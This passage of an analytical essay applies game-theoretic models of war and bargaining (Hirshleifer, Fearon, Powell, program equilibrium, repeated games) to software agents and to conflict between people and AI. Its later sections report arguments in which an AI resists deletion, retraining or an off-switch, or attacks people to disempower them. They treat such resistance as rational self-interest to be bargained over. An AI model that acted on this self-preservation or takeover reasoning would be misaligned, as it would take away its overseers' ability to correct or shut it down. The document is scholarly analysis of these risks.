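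In the ratio form, completely unarmed peace is never an equilibrium. If neither side has any arms, the smallest amount is enough to take everything. Hirshleifer therefore also studied a difference form, in which the odds depend on how many more units of arms one side has:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(g₂ − g₁))).

In this form, k serves the same purpose as m. An unarmed side still has some chance of winning, or keeps some share of what is contested. Hirshleifer expects this form to fit conflicts where there are refuges, information is poor and victors tire. He expects the ratio form to fit conflicts on an open battlefield, with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness.

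With the difference form, peace can hold without any enforcement. In the example with 100 units each, the first unit of arms raises a side's chance of winning by k/4. Because the pool is worth 200, that unit gains the side 50k but loses it half a unit of output on average. If k is 0.01 or less, neither side gains by arming. At k = 0.01, a side that spent all its resources on arms would have only a 73 percent chance of beating an unarmed rival, and the pool would be half as large. Skaperdas concludes more generally that conflict isn't inevitable even when two agents meet only once and have no property rights.

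Peace of this kind can be unequal. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and one side values the prize at 400 while the other values it at 100. The first side spends about 66 on arms and the second spends nothing. The first gets 93 percent of the prize, and the second accepts the other 7 percent because it would have to spend more on arms than it could win back. Skaperdas likewise finds that cooperation is compatible with one agent dominating the other. A lack of fighting is therefore poor evidence that the weaker side is getting a good deal.

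### Defences that make seizure pointless

The models so far assume that the same arms serve for both attack and defence. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares*, separate offensive weapons from fortifications and look for an equilibrium in which claims to property are fully secure and nobody spends anything on offensive weapons.

A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. An owner has a store worth 100 and spends h on walls. A raider sees the walls and then spends g on weapons, which capture a share θg/(θg + h) of the store, where θ measures how effective a unit of attack is against a unit of defence. The raider's first unit of weapons brings in about 100θ/h. If h is at least 100θ, that is no more than the unit costs, so the raider buys no weapons.

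When θ is 0.1, walls costing 10 make the store completely safe and the owner keeps 90. When θ is 0.4, complete safety costs 40 and is still the owner's best choice. Above 0.5, complete safety costs more than it is worth. When θ is 1, the owner does best to spend 25 on walls. The raider also spends 25 and takes half the store, which leaves the owner with 25 after paying for the walls.

The relative cost of attack and defence can therefore decide whether an agent trades, even if the agent doesn't care about the owner's welfare. When θ is low, taking anything from the store by force isn't worth the expense for the raider in this example, so it can profit from the store only by buying. But even if peace holds, neither side can use the ten units spent on defence.

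### Trade between armed rivals

Insecurity can prevent trade altogether. In a model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, two agents can produce goods together and arm to contest them, or each can make an inferior substitute that nobody can steal. If a unit of resources makes γ units of the substitute, both choose it whenever γ is above 1/(1 + m). When m is 1, they give up joint production for any substitute more than half as good. The resources they would spend guarding against theft are enough to make them produce separately, even if neither would cheat the other.

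Trade can also raise the cost of conflict. In Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2001), *Guns, Butter, and Openness*, two small countries contest land that holds oil. Each can use its own labour to make guns or butter. They divide the land according to how many guns each has, then either consume what they have or trade it on a world market whose prices they can't influence. A higher oil price makes each gun more valuable.

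In a worked example of the model, the countries contest 100 units of oil, each has 100 units of labour, and m = 1. Welfare is the square root of oil consumed times butter consumed.

| Regime | Price of oil in butter | Guns per country | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign trade | 1.33 | 33 | 57.7 |
| Trade, cheap oil | 1 | 25 | 62.5 |
| Trade, dearer oil | 2 | 50 | 53.0 |
| Trade, dearer still | 3 | 75 | 50.5 |
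| Trade, very dear oil | 6 | 100 | 61.2 |

If the world price is 1, both countries import oil and have less reason to fight over it, so they gain both from trade itself and from arming less. If the price is 2, they export oil and arm more heavily. Trade at that price would have raised welfare slightly, to 58.9, if they had kept their guns at 33, but the extra guns lower welfare by more than that gain. At a price of 6, all their labour goes into guns, so arming can't rise any further, and oil revenue makes up for the loss.

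Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade and insecure resources*, show why rival countries may be unable to stay out of the world market when the price is in the harmful range. For identical countries, free trade is always an equilibrium at such prices. At some of these prices, each country does better by trading whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither traded. Garfinkel et al. conclude that the gains from trade depend on first solving the problem of insecure resources.

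In these models the rivals sell to the rest of the world. The result changes if they sell to each other. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020), in *Arming in the global economy*, study two countries that specialise in different goods. If one takes more of the contested resource, the other produces less of what the first wants to import, so the price of that import rises. This gives both a reason to arm less, and total arming falls. Using data from around the end of the Cold War, they find that military spending is higher where trade with rivals is costlier, and lower where trade with friends is costlier. They describe this evidence as suggestive. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* uses the changing cost of air transport relative to shipping to isolate the effect of trade on conflict between 1962 and 2014, and finds that more trade makes conflicts between nations less likely and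 less intense.

Even direct trade has a drawback for the stronger side. *Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) describes a model in which trade makes both partners richer now, but they may have a dispute later. The smaller partner gains more in proportion to its size and spends a larger share of its gains on arms. If the two are unequal enough, the larger one can lose more from having a smaller lead than it gains from trade. An agent that wants to stay ahead may therefore turn down a trade that would make it richer.

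### What could differ for software agents

Economists built these models for people and states, so we can only infer how they apply to software agents. Software doesn't get tired, which removes one of Hirshleifer's reasons for using the difference form. Speed might also make conflict more decisive. If an agent can find a flaw in a rival's systems and exploit it everywhere before the rival repairs it, a small lead could be enough to win outright, and m would be high. If repairs spread as fast as attacks, or if nobody can tell in advance whether an attack will work, m would be lower.

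If an agent hides copies of itself on many machines, a rival can't take everything from it with a small force, which makes unarmed peace easier to sustain. But the copies also make defeat less damaging to the agent, which raises F and lowers the break-even probability for an attack. Weapons can be copied too. Once someone has written a program that breaks into one system, using it against a thousand similar systems may take very little effort, which raises θ for all their owners at once. A repair is just as easy to copy, but the owners have to install it. Neither kind of copying does much for an agent that wants zinc, since it still needs machines to carry the metal away and has to get them past the owner's guards.

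Computing power can switch from production to attack within seconds, so a software agent may not need a standing army. That would reduce waste in peacetime but make a rival's strength hard to judge. Owners also have a reason to hide their defences, because revealing how a computer system is protected may help an attacker get in. But if they do, they may have to fight off attacks that a visible defence, such as a wall, would have deterred.

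## Why agents that could settle may still fight

When a hidden defence leads to a fight, both sides suffer losses. Fighting destroys something whoever wins, so two sides that can foresee the likely result should be able to agree on a division beforehand and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this waste as the central puzzle about war and asks what prevents such agreements.

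### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B. A expects p − c_A from war, and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Now suppose they divide the prize peacefully, with x going to A and the rest to B. A does better than in war when x is above p − c_A, and B does better when x is below p + c_B. The divisions between these limits form the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

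If A has a 0.6 chance of winning and each side's costs are 0.1, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. If A's chance rises to 0.9, the range shifts to between 0.8 and 1 but stays just as wide. An advantage in power therefore explains why one side gets more, but not why the two fight. In the break-even formula, the weaker side can raise T by offering more, until the stronger side prefers to settle.

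The result assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Risk aversion widens the range of settlements both sides prefer to fighting. Because c measures a side's expected losses relative to how much it values the prize, a side that badly wants the prize has a low c even if it expects heavy losses.

A settlement within the range avoids the losses from fighting, but it can be much closer to seizure than to trade. If B owned the whole prize before A arrived, B keeps only between 0.3 and 0.5 of it and would have been better off never meeting A. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes this point about people and AI, arguing that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before.

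### Private information and bluffing

Suppose A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning, while B thinks its own chance is 0.7. If each would lose 0.1 by fighting, A won't accept less than 0.5 and B won't accept less than 0.6, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon argues that two fully rational sides with the same information would agree on the odds, so each must know something the other doesn't. They could remove the disagreement by sharing what they know, but they often have reasons not to.

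Fearon gives the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as one example. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had revealed its war plan, the plan would have been less likely to work.

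War can also start when the sides agree on the odds but one doesn't know what fighting would cost the other. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 and its costs are 0.1, while B's costs are either 0.1 or 0.3. A makes a single demand, which B accepts unless it would do better by fighting. If A demands 0.7, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its costs are 0.3, and otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.5 to A. If A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B's costs are high, the larger demand is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 on average. That is more than the certain 0.7, so A makes the larger demand despite the 20 percent chance of war.

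B can't avoid this by announcing that it would lose little by fighting, because it would say the same if it had a lot to lose. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A warning is informative only if a bluffer would have too much to lose by giving it. Mobilising an army meets that condition, but it also makes war more likely.

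Ordinary sales can fail in the same way. If zinc is worth 2 to its owner and 6 to a buyer, the sale may still fall through because the owner insists it's worth 5.5 and the buyer insists on paying no more than 3. More capable agents may be better at reading each other, but they may also be better at bluffing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats failed sales and avoidable wars as related, and concludes that more capable AI may not solve them by default, because both problems come from incentives to hide information.

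In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects people and AI systems to be unusually likely to disagree about their odds of winning a war. Benchmark scores don't translate into those odds, there are no past wars of this kind to learn from, and people who think of AI as permanently docile may put humanity's chances at 100 percent. Uncertainty alone wouldn't cause a war, since both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein's case therefore depends more on the claim that people and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

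Private information explains long wars less well. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites Fearon's later observation that both sides in a civil war usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years, yet many such wars last much longer. Powell also points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about what Hitler wanted. If ignorance had been the only obstacle, learning more should have made a settlement easier.

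### First-strike advantages

Two sides may know everything relevant about each other and still be unable to trust any agreement, because one side will later have reason to break it and can't bind itself now. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Neither can credibly promise not to shoot, and the prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

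Suppose A still wins with probability 0.6 if both sides attack together, but with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. If fighting costs each side 0.1, A will attack unless its share from peace is at least 0.65, and B will attack unless A's share is at most 0.55. No division satisfies both conditions. In general, this happens when the gap between A's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if B does (here 0.3) is larger than the two sides' combined costs (0.2). If A's chances were instead 0.65 when attacking first and 0.55 when B does, the two could still settle on any share for A between 0.55 and 0.65.

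Fearon doubts that striking first often matters enough to rule out every agreement. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantages of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons before July. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of agreements both sides would accept and makes bluffing more dangerous. Agreement could be harder for software agents than for armies if an attack needs only seconds to disable the other side's ability to respond.

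*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game between people and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human capabilities. People choose whether to trust the AGI or shut it down preemptively, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AGI would do at least as well by fighting people who trust it as by cooperating, the only equilibrium is conflict. But the payoffs in this game are fixed, so people can't offer the AGI better terms. The result shows what happens once bargaining has failed, but doesn't explain why no acceptable offer was available.

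### Shifting power

Powell's main concern is rapid change in the balance of power. Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period settles who gets both prizes and destroys 10 percent of their value. The declining side would win a war with a probability of 0.6 now but only 0.1 later. If it fights now, it expects 0.6 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.08.

If the declining side waits, it can get at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising side would win a war with probability 0.9 and expect 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from it, so it won't accept less. That leaves 0.19 for the declining side. Peace can therefore give the declining side up to 1.19, which is more than the 1.08 it expects from war, so a deal exists.

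Now suppose the second period is worth 10. War gives the declining side 0.6 × 0.9 × 11 = 5.94. The rising side can hold out for 8.1 in the second period, so the declining side gets at most 1 + 1.9 = 2.9 from peace, and it attacks. The table below adds two more cases.

| Value of second period | Declining side's later chance of winning | War now yields | Peace yields at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
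| 2 | 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.94 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.94 | 6.50 |

If the declining side's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.1, war becomes better for it than settling once the second period is worth about 1.3 times as much as the first. If the second period is worth 10 times as much as the first, a fall to anything below about 0.44 is enough. Fast growth in the stakes or in one side's capability therefore makes settlement harder.

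When the second period is worth 10 and the declining side's later chance of winning is 0.1, both sides would still prefer some deals to war if someone could enforce them. For example, the declining side could take all of the first period's prize and 5 units of the second's. It would then get 6 rather than the 5.94 it expects from war, and the rising side would get 5 rather than 3.96. But once the second period comes, the rising side can expect 8.1 from fighting, so it has no reason to accept 5. The declining side foresees this and attacks while it's still strong.

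Powell turns this into a general condition. War breaks out if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than the value peace would save. When both periods are worth 1, that amount grows by 0.09, from 0.72 to 0.81, while peace saves 0.2, so the sides can settle. When the second period is worth 10, it grows by 4.14, from 3.96 to 8.1, while peace saves 1.1, so they fight. Powell shows that first-strike advantages work in much the same way, because a side that decides to negotiate shifts power towards its rival by giving it the chance to strike first.

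Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the terms it would have to accept in a later peace, even if it doesn't expect a later attack. The rising side may therefore gain by giving up some of its new strength, if it can do so reliably. In the last row of the table, the declining side's chance falls only to 0.5, and the two can settle.

Goldstein expects AI to produce large and sudden shifts in power, because capabilities grow with computing power and data, sometimes jump, and may grow faster once AI systems improve themselves. To reduce the danger, he proposes capping improvements in capability. He also notes that some bargains would themselves shift power, such as one over whether an AI may improve itself or whether people keep an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power somewhat.

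Another of Fearon's results, which Powell discusses, suggests that limited shifts in power may be manageable. If each small concession changes the balance only slightly, the weaker side gives ground step by step and the two never fight. War can break out when a single concession changes the balance sharply, as when one side gives up a mountain pass. Agents might therefore be able to negotiate over small, measured steps in self-improvement. An off-switch is harder to divide because it either works or doesn't.

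The cost of arming can also make a side prefer eliminating its rival to settling with it. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the unending cost of deterring the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon's remaining explanation is that some prizes don't allow a compromise. In the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War, only one prince could take the Spanish throne. Suppose a throne is worth 1 to both A and B, and war would give A 0.5 and B 0.3. If either is handed the throne, the other gets nothing and would rather fight.

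Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing explanation for war, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses reportedly did when allocating construction contracts. Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A lottery that gives A the throne with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better for both than war, but the loser may reject the result and fight anyway.

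On Powell's account, rational agents fight over something they could have settled because they can't believe each other's information or rely on each other's promises. Software agents might be better than people at overcoming both obstacles.

### Proving strength and keeping promises

The series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines whether capable AGIs would avoid costly conflict without special effort by their designers. Much of the argument is in one part, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*

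If agents can prove how strong they are, the strongest have reason to do so, because weaker rivals will then give way. Rivals will infer that any agent that stays silent is weaker than these, so the next strongest also gain by proving their strength, and so on down the line. This process can stop if proving strength also exposes a weakness. For example, an agent might be unable to show how good its defences are without revealing a gap in them.

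To get around this, Clifton suggests that each agent make a copy of itself, and that the copies inspect each other and report back only what the agents need to strike a bargain. An agent could also disclose its strength on condition that the other first commits to a fair lottery and to not exploiting any weakness it discovers. If such conditional disclosure and commitment are both possible, an equilibrium without wasteful conflict always exists.

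But being able to disclose information can also be a disadvantage. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which a defender does worse with a well-informed AI assistant than with none. The assistant would reveal information whenever that helped in the moment, so it can't credibly promise to stay silent, and the attacker plans accordingly. The defender would be better off if the assistant could commit to silence in advance.

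Clifton suggests that two AGIs could address commitment problems by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the example of shifting power, the successor would control the second period's prize and give 5 units to the declining side. This removes the reason for war, as long as the rising side can't overpower or replace the successor.

### Programs that read each other

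Agents that can read each other's code may be able to make binding promises without a third party. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a computer program to act for them, where each program can read the other's code before choosing an action.

In the neighbours' prisoner's dilemma, each neighbour gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both grab, while a neighbour who grabs alone gets 5. Suppose both submit a program that deals honestly if the other program's text is identical to its own, and grabs otherwise. Both then deal honestly and get 3. If one neighbour submits a different program, the other's program grabs, and the neighbour who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so mutual honesty is an equilibrium even though they meet only once.

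Tennenholtz also proves that programs can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that the players could reach by choosing their strategies, randomly if necessary, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff that the others could force on it. The programs do this by punishing anyone who submits a different program. They resemble older conditional commitments, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of contracts, which bind each party only if the other is bound, and of shops that promise to match a competitor's price. Price-matching can keep prices at the monopoly level, so cooperation between the shops need not benefit anyone else.

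The identical-text rule is fragile, since an extra space in one program would make the programs grab instead of cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that run their opponent's program to see what it does. These programs treat opponents that behave the same way alike, even if their code differs.

Other programs look for a mathematical proof. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each has to prove what the other will do before deciding what to do itself. If there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. By a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, this is enough to guarantee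 that such a proof exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this theory in the proof-checking language Lean and settles an open question about how DupocBot fares against a related program.

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that get only partial information, such as which family of models the opponent belongs to. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when higher-scoring strategies spread over time.

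Suppose that agents are transparent enough for inspection to catch a would-be grabber with probability t. A grabber gets 1 if caught and 5 if not, for an average of 5 − 4t. An honest agent gets 3, so honesty is the better choice if t is above one half. If a successful grab yielded 50 instead of 5, inspection would have to catch about 96 percent of grabbers. Verification good enough for everyday trade may therefore be far too weak when one side could take everything.

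Inspection is also harder outside the game, where an agent might show one program and run another, or keep a second copy elsewhere. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that don't read like a list of instructions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately, which makes inspection more practical but gives up the certainty of a proof. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs for games of this kind, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

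### When the means of commitment arrive too late

Clifton gives several reasons why AGIs might still fight. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Building a more transparent successor may take so long that an agent falls behind its rivals. And some agents may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run simulations that need a lot of computing power.

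Governments face a similar problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One method is to stake something it would lose by breaking the promise, such as its reputation. The loss has to be greater than what an aggressive government would gain by breaking the promise once its power had grown. In the example where the second period is worth 10, the rising side has agreed to keep 5 but could get at least 8.1 by force. To make its promise credible, it would have to stake more than 3.1, although everything in dispute today is worth only 1.

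Patell and Guest add that a government's intentions may change as its power grows, so even an honest promise today may be a poor guide to what it will do later. They consider measures that would make an attack very difficult or impossible, so that rivals wouldn't need to rely on intentions, though some of these measures require technology that doesn't exist yet. They also argue that reassurance needn't be complete, because a rival that is unsure whether the United States will ever gain such power may need only modest evidence of restraint to decide against war.

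### Early commitments and credible threats

Even agents that can commit perfectly must agree on which deal to commit to. Tennenholtz's theorem allows many outcomes, including very unequal ones, and agents that prefer different outcomes may submit incompatible programs.

In the original bargaining example, A could get anything from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose each side must choose between a flexible program and a firm one before it knows the other's choice. Two flexible programs settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A firm program accepts only a split that leaves the other side 0.01 better off than war. A flexible program accepts that split, but two firm programs fight.

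| | B is flexible | B is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | A 0.60, B 0.40 | A 0.51, B 0.49 |
| **A is firm** | A 0.69, B 0.31 | A 0.50, B 0.30 |

A gains 0.09 by being firm if B is flexible and loses only 0.01 if B is firm. So A does better by being firm if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that B is flexible, and the same holds for B. If each thinks the other is equally likely to be firm or flexible, both commit to being firm and go to war, even though each knows the other's strength and costs exactly. Clifton calls this miscoordination, and better verification doesn't prevent it if the agents commit before they can use it.

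The agents could reduce the danger by agreeing on a fallback. If both programs included a clause that settled incompatible demands by a lottery with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, such demands would not lead to a fight. But the clauses must be compatible, and an agent that rushes to commit first may leave its clause out.

Greater credibility also helps agents that make threats. A raider that can prove it will burn a warehouse unless the owner pays makes a stronger threat than one that might be bluffing. If the owner has committed never to pay, the raider's program may burn the warehouse even though neither side gains. Clifton warns that somewhat more credible commitments could therefore increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would remove the information and commitment problems.

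One proposal for limiting the damage is to give an agent a surrogate goal. Its designers would build it to respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, just as it responds to threats against what they value. If someone carries out the harmless threat, nobody loses anything important. The proposal works only if threateners target the surrogate goal, so the agent has to give in to these threats as readily as it would to real ones.

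Some agents may also mind conflict less than others. Clifton notes that rewarding agents in training for beating their opponents, rather than for doing well themselves, could favour spite. A spiteful agent counts some of its rival's losses as gains, so fighting is less bad for it and the bargaining range narrows. If it would always rather see its rival lose than gain anything for itself, there may be no settlement both would accept, however well they can read each other's code.

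## When repeated dealing makes peace pay

Inspection, proofs and treaties are ways to make a single agreement hold. Two parties who expect to deal with each other for a long time may need none of them, because a party that cheats would lose future business with the other.

### Cheating once and paying for it later

In the neighbours' prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 from mutual honesty, 1 from mutual grabbing and 5 from grabbing alone. Suppose they now meet every period, with no known end, and each follows a simple rule: deal honestly until the other grabs, then grab forever. With a discount factor of d, honest dealing is worth 3/(1 − d) to each of them. A neighbour who grabs gets 5 now and 1 in every later period. Honesty is at least as good if

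3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. In general, cheating doesn't pay if the one-time gain is no larger than the loss in each later period multiplied by d/(1 − d). If grabbing alone brought in 50 instead of 5, d would have to be at least 0.96.

This is an example of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. If a game has no known end and the players are patient enough, any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it can last as an equilibrium, much as with Tennenholtz's programs. Grabbing in every period is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows that honest dealing can last without guaranteeing that it will. If both neighbours knew which period was the last, they would grab in it, since they'd have no later business to lose. They would then have nothing to lose by grabbing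 in the period before, and so on back to the first.

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a random draw decided whether the game continued. The probability of another round plays the same role as the discount factor in these games. Players behaved less opportunistically when another round was more likely, and the effect closely matched the theory.

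The neighbours' rule works because the victim is still there next period to punish the grabber. An attacker who kills or disempowers the victim, like one of Fearon's gunslingers, loses no more than the value of future trade with them. If trade is worth v per period and a one-time seizure brings in S, trade is the better choice only when v/(1 − d) is at least S.

### People and AI systems outside the law

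In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use this kind of reasoning to argue that the law should give AI systems some of the rights corporations already have, namely to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their argument concerns systems of roughly human ability, which would have some chance of escaping human control but could not be sure of winning a conflict.

Today an AI system belongs to the company that built it, which can delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein call this the state of nature because the law doesn't protect the AI. A company has reason to replace a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system has reason to resist. Neither side gains much from a limited attack, since the other could regroup and strike back, so each chooses between ignoring the other and trying to disempower it permanently.

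| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000 each | AI 5000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, people 5000 | 3000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters for this result. Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation might be a different game, in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape.

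### Why a right not to be shut down isn't enough

An obvious remedy is to forbid people to delete an AI or change its goals without good reason. The company could still make the AI work almost entirely for human ends. In the model, when people exploit the AI and it doesn't fight back, this rule gives the AI 1500 instead of 0 and people 3500 instead of 5000.

The only equilibrium is then for people to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey, since obeying gives it 1500 and rebelling would give it 1000. People are safe in this equilibrium only as long as they keep exploiting the AI. If they left it alone, it would get 3000 by obeying and 5000 by attacking.

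The arrangement also depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose a lone attacker gets 3999 instead of 5000. People have to leave the AI at least 1000 or it will rebel, and they have to keep at least 3000 themselves or they would rather ignore it than exploit it. Those add up to 4000, but there is only 3999 to divide, so no version of the right works.

Even if a suitable division exists, the AI may not trust people to stick to it. Every unit the right gives the AI is one that people could have taken, so they would gain by repealing the right. They would have more reason to repeal it if they expected the AI to grow stronger, as in Powell's model of shifting power.

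### Contracts and the 1,667 rounds

Contracts differ because both sides can gain from them. Without a court, a sale between people and an AI is a small prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the neighbours' game, since a buyer who has the goods would rather not pay. With a court, the victim of a breach can sue. Salib and Goldstein set the payoffs in that case at 3 each if both sides honour the contract, 2 each if only one does and 1 each if neither does. Each side then does better by honouring the contract, whatever the other does.

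People and AI systems can't use a contract to rule out an attack, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. They can, however, enforce small contracts, such as one that gives an AI computing time in return for a vaccine. The other two rights support these contracts. Without property rights, someone could confiscate whatever the AI earned. Without a right to sue for damage, people could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted their terms.

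Salib and Goldstein then combine the two games. In every round, each side can trade or attack. If both trade, each gets 3 and they play again. If either attacks, play ends and both sides' totals are those in the state-of-nature table. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 a lone attacker gets. Salib and Goldstein conclude that self-interest gives both sides reason to keep trading.

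That calculation leaves out discounting. In a footnote, they write that adding it would "simply mean more iterations were required", but this holds only for very patient agents. With a discount factor of d per round, receiving 3 per round forever is worth 3/(1 − d), which reaches 5000 only if d is at least 0.9994. At 0.9997, the value of trade passes 5000 after about 2,310 rounds. At 0.999, that value never exceeds 3000, however many rounds the players expect.

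The length of a round determines how demanding this requirement is. If the two sides trade daily, 0.9994 corresponds to discounting next year's payoff by about 20 percent, and many agents would be patient enough. If they trade monthly, it corresponds to only 0.7 percent a year. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, which would favour short rounds if each round still brought in 3. Whether peace pays ultimately depends on the income from trade over a given time, compared with what an attack would bring in. An agent that discounts next year's payoff by 10 percent must earn at least a tenth of the prize from trade each year.

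Doubt about the future has the same effect as impatience. Suppose an AI values later rounds as much as the present one but thinks that after each round there is a 0.1 percent chance that people will repeal its rights and end trade. Its expected income from trade is then 3000, so it would do better to attack. A law that is easy to repeal may therefore fail to keep the peace even if nobody intends to repeal it.

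The merged game also favours peace in how it treats past earnings. An attacker ends with 5000 in total, however much it has already earned. A real attacker would usually keep its earlier gains and add the prize to them. In that case, it would compare the prize only with future trade, so 1,667 rounds of past trade would give it no reason to hold back.

### Peace and mutual attack can both last

Even if trade is worth more than 5000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by continuing to trade. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will help.

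Suppose each side must choose between attacking now and trading permanently. Let V be the value of lasting trade and q the probability that the other side trades. Trading is worth qV on average, and attacking is worth 5000q + 1000(1 − q). Trading is therefore at least as good as attacking when q ≥ 1000/(V − 4000).

| Discount factor per round | Value of lasting trade | How likely the other side must be to trade |
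|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Attack is always better |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | 100% |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 0.9997 | 10,000 | 17% |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 4% |

When V is below 6000, trading is worth the risk only if the other side is more likely than not to trade as well. Above 6000, trading is the less risky choice, which game theorists call the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. At 3 per round without discounting, reaching 6000 takes 2,000 rounds rather than 1,667.

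Salib and Goldstein recognise that the game is a stag hunt but argue that risk dominance favours trade because its payoff is far higher than that of conflict. For the game they solve, they establish only that trade is worth more than 5000, which isn't enough to show that it is risk-dominant. Their appendix works through a smaller game of three rounds, in which each round of trade is worth 4 to each side, a lone attacker gets 10 and mutual attack gives 2 each. Trade in all three rounds ties with mutual attack in this game, although they describe it as uniquely risk-dominant. A side that attacks when the other trades gets 10 instead of 12, and one that trades when the other attacks gets 0 instead of 2, so either mistake loses 2. A fourth round would raise the value of trade to 16 and break the tie in its favour.

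The outcome of the small game also depends on whether the payoff from attacking is added to past earnings. Before the last round, each side has earned 8 from trade. If attacking would bring a side's total to 10, trading once more for a total of 12 is better. If the attacker kept its 8 and added 10, its total would be 18, so it would attack, and the fixed last round would undo trade from the start. Salib and Goldstein note that their main result needs a game with no fixed number of rounds.

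### Law as a signal

Because either outcome can last, Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights could also help without changing anyone's payoffs, by showing that people understand the gains from trade and intend to pursue them. Judges, police and companies would also know what to expect of one another. This matters because a company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone bears the risk of retaliation.

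They recommend granting the rights early, as soon as AI systems can use them to their advantage. While AI systems are still weak, people could take everything they produce. Agreeing to share the proceeds would therefore be costly, which makes it a more believable signal than a promise. Later systems would then have less reason to fear an attack.

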